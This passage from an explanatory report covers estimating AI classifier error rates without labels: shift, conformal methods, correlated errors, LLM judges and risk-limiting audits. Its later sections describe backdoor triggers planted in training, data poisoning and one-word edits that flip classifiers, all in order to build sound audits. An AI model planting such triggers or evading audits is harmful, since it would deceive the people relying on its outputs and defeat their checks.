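An estimate based on the wrong assumption can be worse than the old figure. Leest and colleagues tested this on the streaming data, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. When they simulated a real fall in listening, importance weighting was off by 0.01 and assuming no change was off by 0.12. When they simulated the database fault, importance weighting was off by 0.16 and assuming no change by 0.09. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.05 for the fault and 0.41 for the real fall. When both happened together, neither method was more accurate than assuming no change.

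### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Other methods don't require specifying the kind of shift, but they still make assumptions. The simplest uses the tool's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy, which works only if the confidence scores are still calibrated on the new data.

Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence for estimating the error rate on new data. Suppose a tool gets 10% of the labelled old items wrong. People find the confidence score that 10% of all the old items fall below, say 0.7. If 18% of the new items fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 18%. The items below the threshold need not be the wrong ones, but the estimate is accurate only if the share of items below it still matches the share of errors. On a range of image and text collections, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.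 Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method must fail for some kinds of change in the data.

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) train many neural networks for the same task and measure how often each pair agrees, first on the old data and then on the new data. This requires no labels. When they plot the pairs' agreement rates on the new data against those on the old data, using a suitable scale, the points often fall on a straight line. In those cases, the networks' accuracies on the old and new data fall on nearly the same line, so people can use it to estimate a network's accuracy on the new data from its known accuracy on the old data.

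The line held for six of the eight shifts in the main experiments and failed for images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras. Where it held, the estimates were off by two percentage points or less on average. The method has the advantage that people can see whether the agreement points form a line. But inferring accuracy from agreement relies on an observed regularity, which did not hold for other kinds of classifier. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) works out conditions under which accuracies stop following a line, for simple linear classifiers. Roughly, the conditions are that the classifier relies on irrelevant features, the new data shift those features in a harmful direction, and many items lie close to the boundary between classes.

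A recent test on radar shows that confidence can mislead badly. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 71 sets of radar echoes recorded at sea in varying conditions. They trained eight detectors on one set each and ran each on the other 70, which gave 560 cases with known error rates. They compared these rates with estimates made without labels. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, calculated so that cases with high error rates count as much as the more common cases with low ones.

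| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 27.1 | 31.4–31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The confidence methods were least accurate where the detectors did worst, because the detectors often gave wrong answers with high confidence. An operator relying on these methods would have had little warning in those cases.

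Zang and colleagues' own method, optimal transport, estimates a detector's error rate by measuring how much probability would have to move between classes for the detector's outputs to match the class shares in its training data. If half the training echoes were targets and the detector now reports 20%, the estimated error rate is at least 30%. This estimate is reasonable if targets are still as common as before. But if only 20% of the new echoes are targets, even a perfect detector would get an estimated error rate of at least 30%. The method's good results therefore probably depend on the class shares being similar in the training data and the new data. The method can also overlook errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of false alarms and missed targets, and Zang and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this kind.

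### Calibrated scores and abstention

A tool's calibrated scores match how often it is right only on average, and only on data like the data used to calibrate it. Even on such data, the tool may be right much less often for some subgroups than for others with the same score.

A change in the data can break the guarantee without changing any scores. If the "refund" tool gives every flagged message a score of 0.75, that score is correct for the old data and for world A, but in world B only a quarter of those messages are complaints. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) describes the same fault in a common method that adjusts scores to match the accuracy measured on old data. As the shift grows, the true accuracy falls, but the method keeps using the old figure. In Zech and colleagues' X-ray study, the slope relating predicted to actual pneumonia rates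 should have been 1, but it ranged from 0.047 to 10.4 across combinations of training and test hospitals.

With abstention, the tool answers only when its confidence is above a cutoff and passes the other items to a person or a stronger tool. People use labelled items to choose a cutoff that keeps the error rate among answered items below a target. If they fix the cutoff in advance and the tool then makes no errors on 300 random items above it, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% for the error rate on such items. Trying many cutoffs and keeping the best one weakens this guarantee unless people correct for it.

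This too assumes that the new items come from the same source as the labelled ones. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) tested what happens when they don't, using language models that judged other models' answers and abstained when their confidence was low. The researchers set the confidence cutoffs on answers from one group of models and tested them on answers from a different group, in 1,000 random splits. The judges still reached the target level of agreement with people in more than 90% of the splits, though they answered slightly fewer items. Answers from different chatbots have a lot in common, so this result is encouraging for mild shifts.

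### Conformal prediction and conformal selection

Conformal prediction gives each item a set of possible labels, and the set contains the right one with a chosen probability. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, set out the standard method. For a 90% guarantee, it works like this:

1. People take n labelled items that the tool has not trained on.
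2. For each item, they calculate how badly the correct label fits the tool's output, for example as one minus the probability that the tool gave that label.
3. They sort these misfit scores and take the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. For a new item, they report every label whose misfit score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 labelled items, the cutoff is the 90th lowest score. The guarantee requires the new item to be exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 items is equally likely. The new item's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the tool is, though a bad tool produces large, unhelpful sets. If new items tend to be harder than the labelled ones, their scores will mostly rank near the top, and the 90% chance is no longer guaranteed.

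Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all items. In the invented collection of ten million items, a tool that always reported "not a positive" would meet the 90% guarantee while being wrong about every positive. People can avoid this by setting a separate cutoff for each class, using labelled items from that class. The guarantee then holds for each class, and it still holds under label shift because the items within each class look the same as before.

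Conformal selection is better suited to searches, because it limits the expected share of wrong items on the list that people end up with. For each new item, people count the labelled non-positives that scored at least as high, add one, and divide by the number of labelled items plus one. The result, called a p-value, is small if hardly any known non-positive scored that high. To keep the false discovery rate below 10%, they sort the new items by p-value and take the longest list for which

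last p-value on the list × number of new items / length of the list ≤ 10%

The numerator estimates how many non-positives would score high enough to make the list. The labelled non-positives serve much the same purpose as decoys in protein searches. This guarantee also requires the new items to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, and it applies to the list as a whole, so any single item may still be doubtful.

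The method needs many labels when the class is rare. Each item on a list of 9,000 out of ten million would need a p-value no higher than 0.00009. The lowest possible p-value is one divided by one more than the number of labelled items, so people would need at least 11,000 labelled items before they could report such a list.

### What a fresh audit buys

Labelling a random audit sample from the new data makes the labelled items exchangeable with the new ones again, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The number of labels needed depends on how much detail people want.

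Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied how many fresh labels it takes to reset the conformal cutoffs for K classes. If people fix the number of labels per class in advance, the total grows in proportion to

K × log K / ε²

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in any class's cutoff, measured on the scale of the misfit scores, not the tool's error rate. The formula includes K because each class needs its own labels, and log K because all the cutoffs must be accurate at once. Han and colleagues prove that on the order of this many labels is enough if the scores are not too sparse near the cutoffs, and that no plan of this type works with fewer in the worst case.

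The formula gives only how fast the number of labels grows, not the number itself. Halving ε takes four times as many labels, and going from ten classes to a hundred takes 20 times as many. Han and colleagues also give the minimum needed to get any usable cutoff. For a 90% guarantee in every class, with 95% confidence overall, ten classes need 57 labels each and a hundred classes need 79 each, or 7,900 in total. Each class's labels must be for items that truly belong to it. If a class makes up one in a thousand items, finding 57 by random sampling means labelling about 57,000 items.

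To measure a tool's overall error rate to within five percentage points, people need to label at most about 385 randomly chosen items. To measure it that precisely for each of ten classes at once, they may need 788 items per class, or 7,880 in total. For a hundred classes, the total is about 121,000. Most audits will therefore have to measure only the overall error rate and the rates for the few most important classes.

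Fresh labels can also show where the tool has become weak. Zhou and colleagues use half the labels to train a second model that predicts which of the old tool's answers are wrong, and the other half to set the conformal cutoff. The 90% guarantee still holds on average, and in their experiments the sets covered difficult items considerably better. This takes far fewer labels than retraining a large tool.

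### How often to audit again

The best time for a new audit is after a known change, such as a new version of the tool, a new source of data or a new definition of a positive. Time alone may matter less. Dutta and colleagues calculated the performance of one version of the sepsis model every week for almost six months and detected no drift. Performance varied far more between hospitals and between definitions than over time.

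Labeling a small random sample every week is a good way to catch changes that come without notice. Suppose people label 50 random items a week, and the tool's error rate jumps from 5% to 10%. Four weeks of labels should contain about 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If people investigate whenever they find 16 or more errors in four weeks of labels, they have about an 86% chance of noticing the jump after four weeks, and about a 4% chance of a false alarm in any four weeks when the rate hasn't changed. A quarterly audit of 650 items would take the same work but could leave the jump unnoticed for three months, which would mean about 450,000 extra errors for a tool that labels 100,000 items a day.

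Automatic alarms can prompt an earlier audit. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes one for harmful shifts and proves that the chance of it going off when performance has not worsened stays below a chosen limit. But no alarm that uses only unlabelled data can catch every failure, because it would respond the same way in worlds A and B. Simpler alarms that detect any change in the inputs are common in industry, but Leest and colleagues report that such changes correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

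Sometimes the correct answers arrive too late for frequent audits. A lender may wait months to learn who has defaulted, so even its newest error rate describes people who applied months ago. The tool can also influence what gets recorded as the correct answer. Wong and colleagues warn that a sepsis alert may lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Because these orders count towards the definition of sepsis, they could make the alert look correct. The researchers found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that the effect was small.

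For rare classes, checking a weekly sample of flagged items and rerunning the planted items are more useful than labeling 50 random items. Neither check can show that the tool has started to miss a new kind of positive, so an occasional elusion test, which looks for missed positives in a random sample of unflagged items, is still necessary.

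## Does agreement between tools show that they are right?

Running a second tool over a collection takes much less work than having people check the first tool's answers. If both tools give an item the same label, it seems reasonable to trust that label more, but how much more depends on how often the tools make mistakes on the same items.

Suppose two tools each label 90% of yes-or-no items correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%. They agree on 82% of items, and 1 in 82 of those shared answers is wrong, or 1.2%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

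both wrong = e₁ × e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Here e₁ and e₂ are the tools' error rates and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, both tools are wrong on 5.5% of items and both are right on 85.5%, so about 6% of their shared answers are wrong, five times the earlier share.

Without reference labels, people see only the share of items on which the tools agree. Correlated errors raise that rate from 82% to 91%. Two independent tools that were each right about 95% of the time would also agree on 91%, but only about one in 400 of their shared answers would be wrong. People cannot distinguish these cases by the agreement rate alone.

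The difference is much larger when positives are rare. The table shows the results when two tools, each with 90% recall and 99% specificity, search the invented collection of ten million items. The correlation applies separately among the positives and among the other items.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Positives that both flag | 8,100 | 8,550 |
| Non-positives that both flag | 999 | 50,450 |
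| Precision of the shared flags | 89% | 14% |
| Positives that neither flags | 100 | 550 |

One tool alone has a precision of 8.3%, which means that 8.3% of the items it flags are correct. If a second tool flags the same item, that can either make the flag fairly reliable or hardly help.

### Inferring error rates from votes alone

With three or more tools, people can try to work out each one's accuracy without any reference labels. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, to estimate the error rates of doctors when nobody knew the right answer for each patient. The software starts by treating the majority vote on each item as probably correct, then repeats two steps:

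1. It compares each judge's votes with the current guesses to estimate how often that judge gives each label to each class of item.
2. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item, so that votes from more reliable judges count for more.

It stops when the estimates no longer change. A simplified case shows why votes can contain this information. If each tool is equally accurate on positives and non-positives, and errors are independent, then for tools A and B

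2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2 × accuracy of A − 1) × (2 × accuracy of B − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Writing each rate as a decimal, doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root, 0.8, is twice A's accuracy minus 1, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

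The square root could also be −0.8, which would make A right only 10% of the time. People can't rule out from the votes alone that every tool is wrong as often as it seemed to be right, so they have to assume that most of the tools do better than guessing.

Independence enters the full method in the second step, where the software multiplies the judges' probabilities together, much as the Euclid search did with its volunteers' votes. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, write out the terms that this leaves out. For two tools,

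share that both flag = prevalence × (recall₁ × recall₂ + c₁) + (1 − prevalence) × (f₁ × f₂ + c₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the false-positive rates, and c₁ and c₂ measure how far the tools' answers go together within each class. The Dawid-Skene model sets both to zero. Three tools can vote on an item in eight ways, which gives seven independent facts, just enough to find the prevalence and each tool's recall and specificity. The three pairs would add six more unknowns, and there are no votes left to estimate them from.

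The results can be badly wrong when the assumption fails. Suppose A and B learned from the same data, are each right 80% of the time, and agree on 96% of items. C is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs, so it agrees with each of them on 74%. The calculation above then gives A and B an accuracy of 98% and C an accuracy of 75%. It ranks the best tool last because A and B agree with each other more often than with C. These wrong accuracies reproduce all three agreement rates exactly, so nobody could detect the error from the votes alone.

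### How often tools share errors

Experimental evidence against the assumption of independence predates language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which people at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The researchers ran a million tests on them. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

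Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

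Models naturally share some errors because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A wrong reference label would also add to the overlap, since two models that both answered correctly would appear to make the same mistake. But buying from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models.

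Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often anyway. In its simplest form it is

(observed agreement − agreement expected from independent errors) / (1 − agreement expected from independent errors)

For the two 90% tools that agree on 91% of items, this is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

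Adding more models to a panel helps less than people might expect. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

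9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

Adding more such models can't raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were right on 90.9% of items, while independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. Kohli also tried weighting the models by accuracy and combining their votes with the Dawid-Skene method, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

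Many of the sentences were ambiguous, and a model counted as wrong even if 45 of the 100 people had preferred the reading it chose. That probably makes the shared errors look worse than they would on clear-cut items. But people's errors on these sentences were less correlated than the models', so ambiguity probably doesn't fully explain the shared errors.

Knowing how often each pair of tools is wrong together is not enough to work out how often all the tools are wrong together. Suppose three tools label 1,000 yes-or-no items, each is wrong on 100, and each pair is wrong together on 20. If those are the same 20 items for every pair, 2.6% of the unanimous answers are wrong. If each pair is wrong together on a different 20, no unanimous answer is wrong.

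Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted that all would fail on 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also be faults in the answer key. Guo found such faults in many of the photographs that every image classifier got wrong.

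Choosing tools that differ helps, but accuracy seems to matter more. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly. If two tools are each wrong fairly often, they will fairly often be wrong about the same items, even when their errors are independent.

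People often run a second tool and review every item on which the two disagree. In the opening example, this would expose 90% of the first tool's errors if the two tools' errors were independent, and 45% if they were correlated at 0.5. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. The remaining errors are among the items on which the tools agree, and people can measure them only by labeling a random sample of those items.

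### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement supports firmer conclusions than agreement does. When two tools give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to build an alarm that doesn't require the tools to be independent. When it goes off, at least one tool is certainly less accurate than people required.

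In one of their examples, an older language model answered 281 arithmetic problems, and two other models, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Mistral Large marked 27 answers as incorrect, while GPT-4 Turbo marked 234 as incorrect and 47 as correct. Suppose people require each grader to be right on more than half of the incorrect answers and more than half of the correct ones.

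- Mistral Large can have caught at most 27 incorrect answers. If that is more than half of them, there are fewer than 54 incorrect answers.
- GPT-4 Turbo can have recognised at most 47 correct answers. If that is more than half of them, there are fewer than 94 correct answers.

That makes fewer than 148 answers in total, but there are 281. At least one grader must therefore fail the requirement, and we can prove this without solving any of the problems.

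The same reasoning gives a limit for any two tools. The limit is the number of items that one tool marks as positive plus the number that the other marks as negative, divided by the total number of items. At least one of the tools correctly identifies no more than that share of the items in one of the two classes. Here the limit is (27 + 47) / 281, or 26%. According to the answer key, Mistral Large caught only 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, or 11%.

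If both tools mark the same number of items as positive, the sum equals the total and the limit is 100%, so the totals rule out nothing. Comparing the answers item by item can still reveal a problem. The two graders disagreed on 209 of the 281 answers, so they made at least 209 errors between them, and one of them made at least 105. They had actually made 212 and 49 errors, and both were wrong on 26 of the answers. If two tools agree on every item, this comparison can't reveal errors either, since both could be right about everything or wrong about everything.

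*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the alarm to three labels. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and said which answer in each pair was better or whether they tied. The totals alone proved that one grader was right no more than about 46% of the time on at least one label. Measured against human experts' votes, the lowest accuracy was about 14%. The limit calculated from the totals can therefore be far above the real accuracy, and a tool that fails badly may not set off the alarm.

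The alarm also can't identify which tool is faulty. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that the test itself may be at fault, if its questions have no right answers. Human experts agreed on only about 80% of comparisons in the collection these 25 pairs came from. The alarm proves only that no answer key could make both graders as accurate as people wanted. That is a good reason to start checking by hand, and the alarm takes almost no work to calculate.

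### Language models as judges

Companies increasingly use a language model to mark another tool's outputs as right or wrong, and report the share marked right as the tool's accuracy. This figure measures agreement between the two tools, because the model mostly marks as right the answers it would have given.

Even an accurate judge can rank tools in the wrong order. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items. Tool X is right on the same 80 and 5 others, so its true accuracy is 85%. Tool Y is right on the same 80 and 15 others, so its true accuracy is 95%. If the judge marks an answer right when it matches its own, X scores 95%, because it also matches the judge on 15 items that both get wrong. Y shares only 5 wrong answers with the judge, so it scores 85%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the order always reverses in this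 way when every tool is right wherever the judge is right.

Real tools don't fit that pattern exactly, but Kim and colleagues found the same tendency. When they used one model's answers as the answer key, weaker models, especially those from the same company, appeared more accurate than they were, and stronger models appeared less accurate.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family approved 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

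People can correct a judge's scores with a random sample of human labels, for example by prediction-powered inference. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no better than the tool it judges, even the best possible correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many outputs the judge marks.

The proof applies when each score is either "right" or "wrong", people label a uniformly random sample, and the estimates are right on average. "No better" means the judge's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the tool's answers are right. Under those conditions, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth (the R² that determines how many labels a tool saves) can't exceed 0.5.

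To see where the limit comes from, suppose the tool is right on 90% of items and the judge's verdicts are right 90% of the time. At best, the judge catches all of the tool's errors, which are 10% of items, and wrongly rejects another 10% of items. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and R² is 0.44. If the judge is instead equally accurate on right and wrong answers, R² is 0.39, and people need about 610 labels instead of 1,000.

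The limit held up well in tests of real models on general-knowledge questions and chatbot conversations. The savings stayed below half except when leading models judged a much weaker one, and were often far smaller. A judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the tool can save more. If it makes a tenth as many, the limit rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20. This can happen when checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a long calculation. But checking a yes-or-no label is the same task as labelling the item, so the judge has to be better at that task than the tool.

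If a much better model is available, people might simply use it as the tool. If it is too expensive to run on ten million items but affordable for a hundred thousand, it makes good sense to use it as a judge instead. Dorner and colleagues also note that cleverer sampling can save somewhat more than uniform sampling, though in their experiments grouping the items first rarely saved more than a factor of two.

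### Consistency tests that need no right answer

People can also test a tool against itself. In metamorphic testing, they change an item in a way that should not alter its label, run the tool again and check whether the label stays the same. For example, rotating a galaxy image doesn't remove a gravitational lens from it, and changing the sender's name on an email about price-fixing doesn't change what the email is about.

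If altering an item changes its yes-or-no label when it shouldn't, the tool was wrong about either the original or the altered version. Its error rate across both versions of all the items is therefore at least half the share of labels that changed. For example, if 8% of galaxy images get a different label after rotation, the tool is wrong on at least 4% of the original and rotated images combined. This minimum applies to the original images alone only if the rotated ones are no harder for the tool to label.

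The tool from the previous section that marks a message as a complaint if it contains "refund" would do badly on such a test. If people replace "refund" with "money back", all 360 flagged messages in the batch of 1,000 lose their flag. The average error rate over both versions is then at least 18%. The actual rate is 26% in world A and 19% in world B, so the test reveals a serious weakness but can't show which world the company is in.

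Some changes to an input should reverse its label. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both, they must have made the same mistake. Checking for this is one of the few ways to detect shared errors without labels.

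Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, and this contradiction reveals the shared error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and the shared error stays hidden. On three of the datasets, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors after Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes.

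Passing a consistency test is weak evidence that a tool is right, because many kinds of mistake stay the same when the input changes. A tool that mistakes spiral arms for lensed arcs will do so however the picture is rotated, and a tool that flags nothing will pass every such test. Developers can also train a tool on rotated copies of its training images, or on both claims in each pair. This usually makes its answers more consistent, but it can remove contradictions faster than errors. When Gorbett and colleagues trained classifiers on both claims, contradictions revealed as few as 5% of the shared errors on one dataset.

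People also need to check the altered items, because changing a sender's name may turn an email between competitors into one between colleagues, and then the label ought to change. A person can check a hundred altered items fairly quickly, and only has to decide whether each change could matter, which is often easier than choosing the right label.

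## What if someone wants the tool to fail?

An error rate from a random sample describes a tool well when nobody has chosen where its mistakes fall. An opponent can choose. Suppose someone hides a trigger, a detail that makes the tool leave an item unflagged, in 50 of the positives that it would otherwise have found in the invented collection of ten million items. A random audit of 10,000 items has only about a 5% chance of including any of the 50:

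1 − (1 − 10,000/10,000,000)⁵⁰ = 4.9%

Reviewers would have to read about 580,000 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 altered items. They would expect to find about three of them among about 58 ordinary misses, and probably couldn't tell which were deliberate. Missing all 50 would lower the tool's recall only from 90% to 89.5%, even if they were the only documents that proved a fraud.

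The danger depends on where the items come from. People who write emails, loan applications or social media posts may know that a tool will read them, and may gain from a wrong answer. The danger is smaller for a tool that classifies galaxies in telescope images, because nobody can change a galaxy to fool it.

### Items altered to escape detection

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (*Single Word Change is All You Need*, 2024) measured how easily one changed word can mislead a text classifier. Their software took texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and looked for a one-word change that kept the meaning similar but changed the classifier's label. They then retrained the classifier on altered texts and tried again. These are the results for three of their four tasks.

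| Task | Accuracy | Texts that one word could flip | Accuracy after retraining | Texts that one word could flip after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 93.7% | 82.7% | 94.3% | 33.7% |
| Film reviews | 87.7% | 93.5% | 87.5% | 61.8% |
| Hate speech | 94.5% | 92.1% | 93.7% | 64.4% |

If an opponent could alter every news item in this way, the first classifier's accuracy would drop from 93.7% to about 16%. An ordinary audit would not reveal this. It would even make the original hate-speech classifier look better than the retrained one, which was slightly less accurate on unaltered texts but much harder to fool.

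A few words caused many of the errors. The classifier had a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, and each of the most powerful 0.1% could change the classification of up to 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the film reviews, though these figures include changes that made a sentence nonsensical. For example, the word "online" often made the classifier label business news as technology news.

Some of the flips were not really mistakes, since people who read the altered texts judged that only 87% of the news items and 93% of the film reviews still deserved their original label. The classifiers were also small, older models, so the flip rates may not apply to current language models. But those rates include only the flips that the software found, and a better search might find more.

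Such weaknesses matter most when a classifier is used to block unwanted text. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) gives the example of a bank that uses a classifier to stop its chatbot from giving financial advice. The bank would want to know how well the classifier handles the hardest rewordings as well as typical replies.

### Weaknesses planted in training

Someone who influences a tool's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that produces a chosen answer whenever an item carries a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a firm to train a loan classifier. The firm could sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval. The classifier would still reach the promised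 accuracy in the bank's own tests, because genuine applications almost never contain the trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a hidden trigger in any classifier. Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original give different answers. "Efficiently" means in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. The trigger works like a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce, so a tester would have to forge a signature to set it off. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this assumption, but most of cryptography relies on it too.

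This result covers only tests that feed items to the classifier and look at the answers, so an expert who examined the model itself might notice the part that checks signatures. For two simple types of network, the paper proves that even a person with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell a backdoored network from a clean one. In both cases, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for one type also assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the proof for the other also assumes that a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to find.

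Both types have a single hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Developers of modern networks usually adjust every layer, and the paper does not show whether this stronger kind of backdoor would survive that. The paper proves that such backdoors are possible but gives no evidence about how common they are.

The known remedies are partial. Further training may not help, because a trainer can build the network so that the usual kind of further training leaves it unchanged. People can add random noise to each item and average the tool's answers, but this removes only backdoors whose triggers are small compared with the noise, and more noise makes the tool less accurate. A fixed collection is simpler to protect, because this kind of backdoor does nothing until somebody with the key alters an item. If nobody with the key could have altered the collection, the backdoor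 is harmless.

An opponent who can only alter training data has less power than one who runs the training. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers triggers that reach the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The training procedure must have learned the trigger from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. But some of the defender's examples must carry the trigger, and people who don't know what the trigger is may never come across such an example.

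Checking each batch of training data separately isn't enough. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a poisoned set of images, and it misread 9.8% of marked digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images to the training set raised that share to 60.5%.

### Audits that an opponent cannot steer

A supplier can also misreport results without changing the model. It might quote a score on test items it picked, or quietly correct the labels in an audit sample before handing it over. Election officials have a similar problem, because a vote-counting machine may be faulty or tampered with. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a check that works whatever the cause of the error.

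1. Officials publish the result and, if the machine can report it, how the machine read each ballot.
2. Only then do people draw a random sample, by a method that observers can verify.
3. They read the sampled paper ballots, and go on drawing more until the evidence for the published result is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand.

The risk limit, which defines "strong enough", is the largest chance that the audit stops short of a full count when the published winner actually lost. Publishing the labels before drawing the sample prevents anyone from correcting only the labels that the sample picks. An opponent who tampered earlier couldn't have known which ballots to leave alone. In Georgia's audit of its May 2026 primary, the secretary of state opened the draw to the public and rolled ten-sided dice to choose batches of ballots, as Governing reported.

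The same method can check a total from an AI tool. Suppose a tool sorts ten million public comments on a proposed law and reports that 60% support it. The government wants to check whether a majority does, with a risk limit of 10%. Lindeman and Stark's simplest rule starts with a score of 1. People draw comments at random and read them, multiplying the score by 1.18 for each supporting comment and by 0.82 for each opposing one. They accept the claim if the score passes 9.9. If it falls below 0.011, they stop sampling and count all the comments.

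If the first 14 comments all support the law, the score is 1.18¹⁴, or 10.15, and the audit ends. If 60% of all the comments support the law, the audit takes about 120 comments on average.

If support is really 50%, the score doesn't grow on average, because half of 1.18 plus half of 0.82 is 1. So its chance of ever climbing from 1 to 9.9 before it falls to 0.011 is at most about 10%, and lower if supporters are a minority. This limit holds no matter how the false majority came about, even if people look at the score after every comment. Several of the stopping rules for document searches lack that guarantee. *RiLACS* (2021) gives a more general version, which produces a series of intervals. People choose the probability that all the intervals contain the true value, so they can stop at any point.

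Counting all ten million comments may be impossible, and the government would then have to treat the claim as unconfirmed. Close results also require reading far more comments, an average of 480 when the true share is 55% and 3,860 when it is 52%.

A comparison audit can save much of this work by checking the machine's published label for each sampled ballot. If all the labels are right, a 10% risk limit requires

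sample size = 4.8 / margin

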